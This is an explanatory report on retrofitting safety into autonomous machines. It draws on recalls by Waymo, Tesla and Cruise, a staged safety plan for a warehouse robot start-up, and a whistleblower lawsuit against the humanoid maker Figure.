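| 3. Choose a remedy | Looks for a design change first, then a protective device, then a warning | The remedy is mostly warnings, or users can switch it off |
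| 4. Look for new hazards | Repeats the hazard analysis for everything the remedy affects | The robot brakes or swerves where it didn't before |
| 5. Test | Re-creates both injuries with a dummy hand, then repeats the old tests | The repaired robot behaves like the old one |
| 6. Release in stages | Updates 10 robots, then 100, then the rest | Updated robots have more incidents per hour than the others |
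| 7. Measure | Compares incidents per hour before and after | The rate doesn't fall, or nobody recorded the hours |

In step 2, the recorded data usually narrow down the cause:

- If the hand is visible in the sensor data and the software still lowers the box, the fault is in the software.
- If the hand doesn't appear in the data, the problem is sensing.
- If the software commanded a stop and the arm kept moving, the problem is mechanical.
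- If everything worked as designed, but staff were reaching in because the robot was slow, the cause lies in how people use it.

Software updates can address some hardware problems. Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars in early 2025 because stress on a circuit board could weaken their power steering, and it addressed the problem with a remote software update, according to Quartz (2026).

Step 4 is easy to skip when the remedy only makes a machine more cautious. But a more cautious machine may brake unnecessarily, which is dangerous if someone is close behind. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas for four years and closed the case in July 2026 because it had found little demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). Unexpected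 braking might be more dangerous in a robot carrying a tall load.

Road vehicles have the best public records of retrofits, because manufacturers have to report every safety recall to NHTSA. A "recall" in these reports is often just a software update.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In September 2025, some driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, began to stop for such buses and then drive on. In the case that led to the first federal inquiry, NHTSA found that one of the taxis had driven around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off.

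Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the problem to an interaction between old and new software. The cars already had a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a waiting Waymo car as blocking the bus and drove the car on to clear the way.

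| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | First known event, found by Waymo's own monitoring |
| October | Engineers identify the cause and write a fix |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to send the fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | All 3,067 affected vehicles receive it in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

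The repair took 56 days from the first known event to the last car. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions in that time. Its chronology doesn't mention any restriction on driving near schools, so the company seems to have skipped step 1. The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said the software was fixed, and asked the company to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). Waymo declined. It believed its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do, which may be true, but the cars could still have the fault.

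A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Most of the incidents came after the fix, but the period after the fix was also much longer. If the count runs from mid-September 2025 to early November 2026, about 85% of the incidents would fall after the fix even if nothing had changed. If only slightly more than half did, the rate fell by about 80%. Adjusting for growth in the fleet would make the improvement larger, and adjusting for school holidays would make it smaller. The total is hidden in the public filing, and Waymo says its cars have had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came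 After the* (2026)). Still, engineers had written a fix for a specific fault, so the number of incidents should have dropped close to zero.

The fault also shows that a staged release can reveal little about rare events. The 12 citations came over about 50 days, or 1.7 a week across the fleet. If Waymo had first tried the August release on a tenth of its cars for two weeks, it would have had about a 70% chance of seeing no citations. A large fleet makes it faster to check whether a repair worked. If the repair had changed nothing, the whole fleet would have had only about a 3% chance of going two weeks without a citation. A company with 30 cars would need almost four years without a citation to have equally strong evidence that its repair worked.

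### Restricting the cars first

Waymo acted much faster when one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected the water and slowed down but kept driving. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from higher-speed roads that were likely to flood. Waymo's recall covered 3,791 vehicles (Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)).

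A restriction like this can protect people within hours because nobody has to understand the software fault first. But it protects them only in the conditions that trigger it. Neither the weather controls nor the maps would account for a street flooded by a burst water main on a dry day. NHTSA treated the restriction as an interim remedy and required Waymo to report a final one.

Freeway construction zones have been harder for Waymo. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handle closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software, and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).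 The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

In late November, Waymo issued another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. It had no final fix, and the cars are staying off freeways for now (Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

The first diagnosis was probably too narrow. Better handling of planned closures helps with a signposted ramp in Phoenix but not necessarily with a row of cones in California. If a similar but not identical incident follows a repair, the company should go back to step 2 and look for what the incidents have in common. One of the causes Waymo gave in its July recall report was that the software prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the construction zone. The school bus fault was also a conflict between two sensible behaviours.

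### What only operation reveals

The best argument for retrofitting is that some hazards are almost impossible to find any other way. A good hazard analysis at the start would have included the possibility of a car passing a stopped school bus, but it could not have found the cause, which was a change to the prediction software years after the first design.

Testing would probably have missed it too. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about 2 million miles a week in autumn 2025, or about one of these citations per 1.2 million miles. Ten test cars, each driving as much as an average Waymo taxi, would have needed about three and a half years to get one. Waymo had an earlier recall over collisions with chains and gates (Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*), which a team might also not think to put on a test track.

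Once a company knows the cause of a problem, it can correct every vehicle at once. Waymo updated its whole affected fleet in 13 days, faster than a city could retrain all its human drivers. A start-up that waits until it has thought of every hazard will never release its robots, and the people who would have been safer with them will go without them.

However, this kind of discovery uses the public as test subjects. The students in Atlanta hadn't agreed to help Waymo find a software fault. The argument for learning from operation is much stronger when the company has already limited how badly an undiscovered fault can hurt someone. Waymo makes a version of this point when it says its cars' sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working as they passed the buses.

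### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. The driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles, and reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient or Autopilot wasn't to blame. From the remaining 467, it found that the checks on drivers' attention were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving. At least 13 fatal crashes involved misuse that Tesla could have foreseen (NHTSA, *Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024).

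Tesla disagreed with the analysis but recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023 (Tesla, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*, 2023). The decision had taken 28 months. The update went out faster, reaching about 90% of the cars by the end of March 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025 (Tesla, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026).

In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. By then it had found 20 crashes of cars with the new software, and it described them in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). The table compares these crashes with those from the original investigation.

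| Type of crash | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hits something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| The car loses grip, for example on a wet road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| The driver switches Autosteer off by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The totals can't be compared directly, because the first covers several years and the second only a few months in which many cars didn't yet have the update. But the mix of crash types is almost identical. One part of the remedy targeted accidental switching-off, so if that part worked better than the rest, the share of crashes involving accidental switching-off should have fallen. Twenty crashes are too few to prove much, and the mix would also stay the same if the update had reduced every type equally.

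To find out, NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven each week with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. This is a good design for step 7 because cars without the update provide a comparison in the same weeks and weather, although owners who install updates late may also drive differently. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of one of the new checks after release and sent out separate updates for skids and some high-speed collisions, which makes it harder to tell what the recall achieved. NHTSA doesn't seem to have published a result by December 2026.

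### What the update couldn't change

Tesla could only work with the hardware in each car. The updated software suspends Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignores the warnings. The suspension comes after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether the software can use a camera inside the car. When NHTSA tested the update with this camera covered, the warnings started no earlier than before. Without a usable camera, the software can check for hands on the steering wheel but can't detect where the driver is looking. The warehouse company has the same problem if its robots have no sensor that can detect a hand behind a box.

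Older design decisions also limited the remedy. Tesla intended Autosteer mainly for controlled-access highways, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. The update still allowed this but required drivers to pay more attention near traffic lights and stop signs. Restricting Autosteer to suitable roads would have been a stronger remedy, closer to what machinery engineers call inherently safe design, but it would have taken away something many owners used every day. In Fortune (2024), Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, accused Tesla of trying "to do the least possible remedy".

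The third difficulty is that people get used to how a machine works. On many Teslas, turning the wheel a little too hard cancels Autosteer but leaves the cruise control on, so the car keeps its speed while nobody steers. The update added a setting that cancels both, which slows the car noticeably. But owners of existing cars had to turn the setting on themselves, so a driver who never opens the menu doesn't get that part of the repair. Owners could also turn it off again while driving. Tesla may have made the setting optional because a change in the controls could startle drivers who had used the old ones for years.

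Warehouse staff adapt in the same way. If they have learned that the robot always lets them go first, they will keep stepping in front of it after an update makes it stop later. The company can repaint the updated robots or change the sound they make, and should watch for near misses in the first weeks, when old habits are strongest.

### Cruise

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, repaired its cars but still closed. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but still hit her. The software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over, normally a safe response, and dragged her about 6 m.

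California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operation everywhere, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles for a software update that keeps the car still after a crash of this kind. In its recall report, Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even a fleet driving 2 million miles a week would take between five weeks and a year to encounter one.

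Nobody could check the repair on the road, because Cruise never returned to driverless service. The company paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business after putting more than $10 billion into it. GM cited the cost of expanding and growing competition, so the crash was only one factor. Cruise fixed the software in weeks but had no comparable way to restore trust. A company in step 1 should give regulators the complete recording immediately, even if it looks terrible.

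| Recall | Vehicles | Remedy | Before | After | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot, December 2023 | 2,031,220 | Stronger warnings and checks | 467 relevant crashes | 20 crashes by spring 2024 | No published result from NHTSA's inquiry, apparently |
| Waymo school buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Software fix | 12 citations | Most of the incidents NHTSA counted | Inquiry open |
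| Waymo floods, May 2026 | 3,791 | Restriction | 1 event | No published figures | Final remedy was still in development in May |
| Waymo freeways, July 2026 | 3,871 | Restriction, then software fix | 13 entries into construction zones | New recall over 11 entries into closed lanes | Cars off freeways |
| Cruise, November 2023 | 950 | Software fix | 1 serious injury | No driverless service | Closed |

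None of these companies seems to have published what its update cost. For Waymo, the lost freeway trips may well cost more than the software.

### When a technician has to do it

Robot makers rarely publish what a physical recall costs, but GM's recall of the Chevrolet Bolt, the electric car on which Cruise based its driverless vehicles, offers a rough guide. In 2020 and 2021, GM recalled about 142,000 Bolts because their batteries could catch fire. It set aside about $2 billion, or about $14,000 per car, mostly to replace battery modules. The battery supplier, LG, agreed to cover $1.9 billion. GM later installed monitoring software in many of the newer cars and replaced only the batteries in which it found a fault.

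Batteries are unusually expensive, so adding a sensor or brake to a robot should cost much less. Getting every machine repaired is a more general problem. American recalls that require a workshop visit typically reach only two thirds to three quarters of the cars, because owners move, forget or can't spare the time. Tesla's remote updates reach far more. The Autopilot update reached 98.8%, and according to the figures in Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026), an update for cars that might not detect an open bonnet had reached 99.3% by mid-2026.

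An update with a higher completion rate than a physical repair can still prevent fewer injuries. Suppose the repair removes a hazard but reaches 70% of the fleet, while the update reaches 98.8% and prevents half the injuries on the machines it reaches. The repair prevents 70% of all injuries and the update 49%. To match the repair, the update would have to prevent about 71% of injuries on the machines it reaches. A company can also do both, starting with the update while it makes the parts for the repair.

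Retrofits should be easier to complete for the warehouse robots than for private cars, because the company knows where the robots are and can stop an unrepaired one from starting. Waymo has the same advantage because it owns its cars, so it could reach all of them without writing to individual owners.

### What to build in for later

The successful parts of these repairs depended on equipment and software that the companies already had:

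| Provision | What it makes possible later | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of sensor data, commands and software versions | Finding the cause and comparing rates | The company has to guess |
| Remote updates with a way back to the old version | Repairing the whole fleet in days | A technician visits each robot |
| Remote restrictions by place, task and speed | Protecting people before the cause is known | The company stops everything or nothing |
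| Spare computing capacity | Adding a filter or a second model | New checks slow down the old ones |
| Spare mounts, connectors and power | Adding a sensor | The company redesigns the body |

A retrofit starts with logging because every later step uses the logs. Waymo found the first school bus event through monitoring, although nobody had issued a citation for it. The logs have to include ordinary hours as well as incidents so that a company can calculate an incident rate.

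The 2006 Segway recall is an example of the second row. The maker recalled about 23,500 of the self-balancing scooters because they could suddenly reverse and throw off the rider. The fix was only new software, but owners had to take their scooters to a dealer or service centre to get it.

An update channel is also a hazard. The school bus fault reached Waymo's cars through an update, and anyone who breaks into the channel could change a thousand robots at once. The company therefore needs to sign its updates, so that robots reject updates from anyone else, and to keep an earlier version it can restore quickly. It also helps to assess planned updates before selling the robots, so that the updates don't count as substantial modifications under the EU's machinery rules.

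A remote stop is cruder than a restriction but works when nobody knows what to restrict. It has to leave the robot in a safe state, which for Digit meant adding a controlled stop so that it wouldn't fall over. The company should also check that a robot stopped in a warehouse aisle doesn't block a fire exit.

Spare computing capacity is the provision a start-up is most likely to cut, because it costs money on every robot and does nothing in a demonstration. Suppose the company adds a hand detector to a fully loaded computer, and the extra work adds a 0.1 s delay to the function that stops the robot for people. A robot and a worker approaching each other at 2.6 m/s then need another 0.26 m between them, so a change meant to prevent crushed hands would make collisions in the aisles more likely. The company can avoid this by running the stop function on a separate safety controller or by buying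 a computer with spare capacity.

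## Deciding what to do first and what can wait

Logs, spare computing capacity and a mount for a second scanner all cost money before the robot brings in revenue. A small company can't do everything in its first month, but it can rank its safety decisions by how much they would cost to change later. The arm's weight belongs near the top of that list, and the warning labels can wait until the week before delivery.

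### Five stages

For the warehouse robot, the order might look like this:

| Stage | Decide now | Can wait | What a reviewer should see before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Operating domain; weight and strength of the arm; brakes; sensor positions; motor drives with a safe torque off input; room for a safety controller; whether the VLA outputs a readable plan | Filter settings; documents that depend on unfinished standards | A dated hazard analysis, and a drawing that changed because of it |
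| Laboratory prototype | An emergency stop that bypasses the main computer; a keep-out zone; what the logs and demonstrations record | Certified sensors; joint training with a filter; most refusal training | Measured stopping distances and impact forces; a near-miss log |
| Fenced pilot | Gate switches that stop the robot; who may enter; signed updates; legal duties | Working among people | Records of every stop and every entry; test results for the people detector |
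| Product | Limits that the robot enforces itself; the function that stops it for people; which updates to plan for; who can refuse a release | New tasks, grippers and sites | A safety case that someone outside the project has tried to break |
| Fleet | The incident rate that triggers a pause; remote restrictions; repair staff | Improvements unrelated to a known hazard | Before each expansion, a timed drill and incidents per hour for each software version |

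Of the choices made at the concept stage, the choice of sensors has the least obvious consequences. Phil Koopman, an automated driving expert, thinks the long argument over lidar (laser ranging) in self-driving cars is really about data, as he explains in the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*. A company with a few well-equipped test cars can pay people to label its recordings and train separate components for perception and planning. A company that sells a million cars with cheap cameras gets far more recordings than anyone can label, which pushes it towards a single network that turns images directly into driving commands. Koopman thinks rare cases are harder to handle in such a network. A start-up that leaves out lidar at the concept stage may therefore also be choosing how it will train its system years later.

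A consultant can write a hazard analysis in a week without it affecting the design, so the reviewer should also ask for the drawing. If the team moved the scanner because of the crouching worker, an older drawing will show it in its previous position.

People stand next to laboratory prototypes even though nobody buys them. In an interview quoted in Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026), Brett Adcock, chief executive of the Californian humanoid maker Figure AI, said the company has "well over a thousand" robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff. For a prototype, modest evidence is enough. If the warehouse robot makes 30 test stops and never overruns the expected distance, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about one stop in ten would overrun. That is enough for a taped-off laboratory floor but not for a shared aisle. If the near-miss log is still empty after six months with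 a new robot, people probably aren't recording near misses.

The robot never meets anyone during the fenced pilot, but the team can still run its people detector without letting it control the robot. The sensors detect staff passing outside the fence, and the software records when it would have stopped the robot. If 20 people an hour walk past each of five robots, the pilot collects 30,000 encounters in 300 hours, or about eight weeks of single shifts. That is about as many as a team needs to validate a pair of cheaper sensors. Someone has to compare the results with an independent recording, such as ceiling camera footage, because the detector's own records don't include the people it missed. These encounters are also easier than the ones that matter, since they involve the same few dozen people, mostly upright and on the far side of a fence.

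Once the fence is removed, the machine has to enforce the limits of its operating domain. Koopman points out that traditional safety standards assume a person decides when it is too dark or icy to operate, whereas an autonomous machine has to decide this itself. To enforce a dry-floor limit, the warehouse robot could measure wheel slip whenever it brakes and slow down if the slip increases.

The most useful evidence for a fleet is a drill in which the company sends every robot a harmless restriction, such as a slightly lower top speed, and times how long the last one takes to confirm. Some robots will be switched off or out of radio range, and in an emergency these would still have the old software. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for physical AI safety, warn that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes.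 If ten technicians each get to two robots a day, a thousand robots take 50 working days. A permanent network connection avoids the visits, but Alt and colleagues note that it raises privacy concerns.

### The case for waiting

Many prototypes, probably most, never reach a customer, and the task a robot is designed for keeps changing. A company that starts with a robot for unloading boxes may find that its customers would rather pay for one that unloads sacks, which needs a different gripper and perhaps a different arm. Early requirements are often wrong, and the break-even calculation showed that early safety work has little advantage when late fixes are cheap and the design is still changing.

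The best argument for waiting is that a young company doesn't yet know whether its robot works. In September 2026, Figure reported that its robots had completed 237 of 420 household trials, about 56%, in homes they hadn't trained in. A start-up with similar results that can afford one more engineer will want that engineer to work on the failures, because its safety work protects nobody if the company runs out of money before the robot works.

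Some of that work also makes the robot safer, since a robot that drops fewer crates is less likely to drop one on someone. Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking, who founded the Physical AI Safety Institute, write in the institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* that published robot models typically succeed at 80–90% of tasks in controlled tests. They expect developers to fix the remaining failures without outside pressure, because nobody would buy a robot that fails so often. They are concerned instead about models that do well in tests and then cause unexpected harm in use. A customer notices within a day that a robot can't pick up boxes, but may take a year to discover that it will put solvent next to a heater.

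These arguments are good reasons not to do everything at the start, but they are weaker against doing the work in stages. Suppose a complete safety programme costs $2 million, split as in this invented example:

| Stage | Chance of getting this far | Safety budget for the stage | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 100% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Laboratory prototype | 60% | $150,000 | $90,000 |
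| Fenced pilot | 30% | $400,000 | $120,000 |
| Product | 10% | $1.4 million | $140,000 |
| Total | | $2 million | $400,000 |

A team that does all the safety work at the start spends $2 million whatever happens, while a team that works in stages spends $400,000 on average. A team that postpones it all until the product stage spends an average of $600,000 if late work costs three times as much, or $400,000 if it costs twice as much. Postponing everything therefore saves money over working in stages only if late work costs less than double. Even then, the team has run a prototype and a pilot with no protection for the people around them.

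Staging also helps when the requirements turn out to be wrong, because some early decisions still hold when the task changes. If the company switches from boxes to sacks, it still needs the brakes and the safe torque off input. The gripper's force limit will probably have to change, but it didn't need to be set early.

The argument about failed trials also has a gap, because a success rate of 56% doesn't show how the other attempts ended. A robot that stands still in front of the dishwasher and one that drops a pan on somebody's foot both count as failures. Recording how each attempt failed takes almost no effort, and it lets the team see which failures are also safety problems.

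### Restricting the robot and leaving room

The natural compromise is to restrict where the robot works and leave room in its body for later safety functions. Digit's fenced work cells were one such restriction. According to Alt and colleagues, most jobs that involve contact currently require a fence or similar equipment, so a fenced pilot is normal. The company can find out whether the robot can do the job and still afford to make it safe around people afterwards.

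This fails when the restriction stops the robot from doing the job the customer wants it for. A household robot can't do the dishes from behind a fence. Adcock says that Figure will sell to consumers only once it has proven safety and reliability, and that customers will probably lease the robots. Leasing would make later repairs easier because the company keeps control of the machine, but a toddler could still be in the kitchen with the robot.

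A fence also won't contain a battery fire or protect people who have to go inside to clear jams. If each of five cells jams four times a shift and the warehouse runs two shifts a day, staff go in 40 times a day, or 10,000 times in a year of 250 working days. The switch that stops the robot when the gate opens is therefore a safety function the team can't postpone.

Restrictions also loosen over time. The customer might ask to leave the gate open during a busy week before Christmas, and if nothing bad happens, it stays open in January. The only defence is probably to write down before the pilot what evidence would justify opening the gate, and to design the robot so that it can't run until the gate is shut.

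Finally, the space the team left for later additions may turn out to be useless. A bracket for a second scanner doesn't help if a longer gripper now blocks the scanner's view, or if the connector can't supply enough power. The team can check this by borrowing a scanner, fitting it for a day and driving the robot around. Few teams will run this test, because it improves nothing that a customer or investor can see.

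### Why teams wait too long

Investors have to judge a robotics company years before it has much revenue, and a video of a robot doing something new is easier to judge than a stopping distance. Fortune (2025) reported that Adcock's public claims about Figure's work for BMW differed from what BMW said was happening at the time. BMW declined to comment on the difference, and Figure didn't respond. Five months later, Figure announced more than $1 billion of new funding at a $39 billion valuation. Investors may have had other good reasons for confidence, but the report evidently didn't deter them.

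Häon and Stocking estimate that by mid-2026, companies had raised over $18.7 billion to build robot models and humanoids, and that dedicated funding for the safety of these models "rounds to zero". The comparison is a little unfair. The first figure covers whole companies, including the engineers who fit their emergency stops, while the second covers only money set aside for safety. The first also includes $1.23 billion raised by World Labs, whose models have uses besides robotics. Anything under $50 million would round to zero in a table that rounds to the nearest tenth of a billion dollars. Häon and Stocking were also asking for donations, which gave them a reason to present a stark contrast. But even if safety received $50 million, that would be less than 0.3% of the total.

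The skills are also scarce. Koopman names four areas that a team building embodied AI has to understand, and blames many of the problems with robotaxis on teams that were weak in one of them:

- **Safety engineering** means identifying hazards and reducing the risks. Koopman says that driving around to see what happens doesn't count.
- **Security** matters because an attacker can undo the safety work. Häon and Stocking add that robots tend to run their models on board to avoid delays, which makes the models harder to protect than a chatbot on a company's own servers.
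- **Machine learning** breaks an assumption behind older safety methods, that software does the same thing every time it runs.
- **Human factors**, a field that overlaps with human-computer interaction, covers how quickly people react, how much they can take in, and the mistakes they make.

The last area is easy to neglect because a human supervisor looks like a cheap safety measure. Koopman says that remote supervisors can take tens of seconds to respond. If the person watching the warehouse robot takes 10 seconds, the robot travels 10 m in that time. Supervisors also make mistakes. In one case he describes, a Waymo car asked a remote assistant whether a traffic light was red, and the assistant wrongly answered that it was green. The car drove on, and a rider on a small motorcycle fell while trying to avoid it.

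Koopman's view is based on expert judgement, not a count of failed companies. A start-up with eight employees can't hire four specialists, but it can hire a safety engineer for a few days a month and make a named person responsible for each of the other areas. Häon and Stocking say that few people combine robotics, model alignment and safety engineering, and that research on robot models usually needs a physical robot as well as computers. They plan to train such people, so again they stand to gain from the shortage, but anyone who has tried to fill such a job would probably agree with them.

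A company with the money and skills to do safety work can still defer it if the people who understand the risks can't stop a release.

### Gruendel's lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, a robotics safety engineer who had worked at Amazon, joined Figure in autumn 2024 and became its head of product safety. On 21 November 2025 he sued the company in a federal court in northern California, claiming it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives (Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025)). Figure denies his allegations.

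Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* gives the fullest summary of the lawsuit. Gruendel alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no incident reporting and no risk assessment for the robots. He also alleges that the only other person responsible for worker safety was a contractor whose experience was in making chips. According to the complaint, Adcock and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved Gruendel's safety roadmap but told him they disliked written product requirements.

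The allegation about investors is the most serious for anyone judging a company from outside. Gruendel alleges that Figure showed investors a detailed safety roadmap, which they liked, and that management then cut it back. He says he warned management that this "could be interpreted as fraudulent". Kalil, in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the filing, adds that the cuts allegedly came after the funding round closed. Executives also allegedly blocked several safety measures that would have made the robot less impressive to investors.

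Gruendel also alleges that Figure dropped its work on a certified emergency stop and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer didn't like how it looked. According to DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of the complaint, nobody responsible for safety had approved the removal. Gruendel says that in impact tests in July 2025, the robot hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also describes a malfunctioning robot that narrowly missed an employee when it punched a steel refrigerator door, leaving a gash about 6 mm deep in the door.

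Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, a few weeks after giving him a pay rise and a good review. He says the company told him it was changing direction. A spokesperson later told CNBC that Figure had dismissed him for "poor performance" and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. The difference between the two reasons proves little, because employers often give a softer reason in person than the one they believe. Kalil also found a public post from June 2025 in which Gruendel praised Figure's "safety-forward approach". The post was mainly about the robot's battery, but the praise is slightly at odds with his complaint.

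Modern Robotics, a small trade site, reported on 6 December 2026 that none of the claims had been tested at trial. A verdict may not settle whether the robots were dangerous. One of the California laws Gruendel relies on requires only that he reasonably believed he was reporting a violation. Under another, a court presumes retaliation if an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, though the employer can try to prove otherwise. Much of the case could therefore depend on why Figure dismissed him.

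If Gruendel's account is accurate, he had a senior title and could write to the chief executive directly, but he couldn't keep a safety feature on the robot. A company can avoid this by giving one person the right to refuse a release and letting only the board overrule that person, in writing. The risk is that this person never approves anything, so the team should agree on the pass marks before it runs the tests. Investors could help by paying out part of the money only when the company produces the evidence due at each stage, because seeing a roadmap once doesn't tell them whether the company is still following it.

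### A short test

Someone reviewing a project can ask these questions in an afternoon. It's best to ask an engineer as well as the chief executive, and to request the document or demonstration each time.

| Question | Answer that counts against the project |
|---|---|
| What did the hazard analysis change in the hardware? | Nothing, or the analysis is newer than the design |
| What stops the robot if the main computer freezes? | A stop command that passes through the main computer |
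| Where must the robot not work, and what keeps it out? | A sentence in the manual |
| Which later safety function have you left room for, and have you tried fitting it? | "There's plenty of space in there" |
| How many near misses did you have last quarter? | None, or nobody counts them |
| Who covers safety engineering, security, machine learning and human factors? | One name for all four, or "we'll hire after the next round" |
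| Who can refuse a release? | The person who promised the delivery date |
| How does today's safety plan differ from the one your investors saw, and who approved the changes? | Items have disappeared, and nobody can explain why |
| What safety work have you postponed, and what will make you start it? | "Nothing", or "we'll get to it" |

The answer to the last question is probably the most revealing, because every project has postponed something. A good answer includes the missing safety function, the restriction that compensates for its absence, and the event by which that function must be in place, such as the first day the robot operates without a fence.

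A bad answer to the first question shows that the company didn't design safety in from the start, even if it claims otherwise. It doesn't show that the machine is dangerous. The F-16's collision avoidance system, which was also a retrofit, would fail the same question. A company with a good retrofit should call it a retrofit and show the test results.
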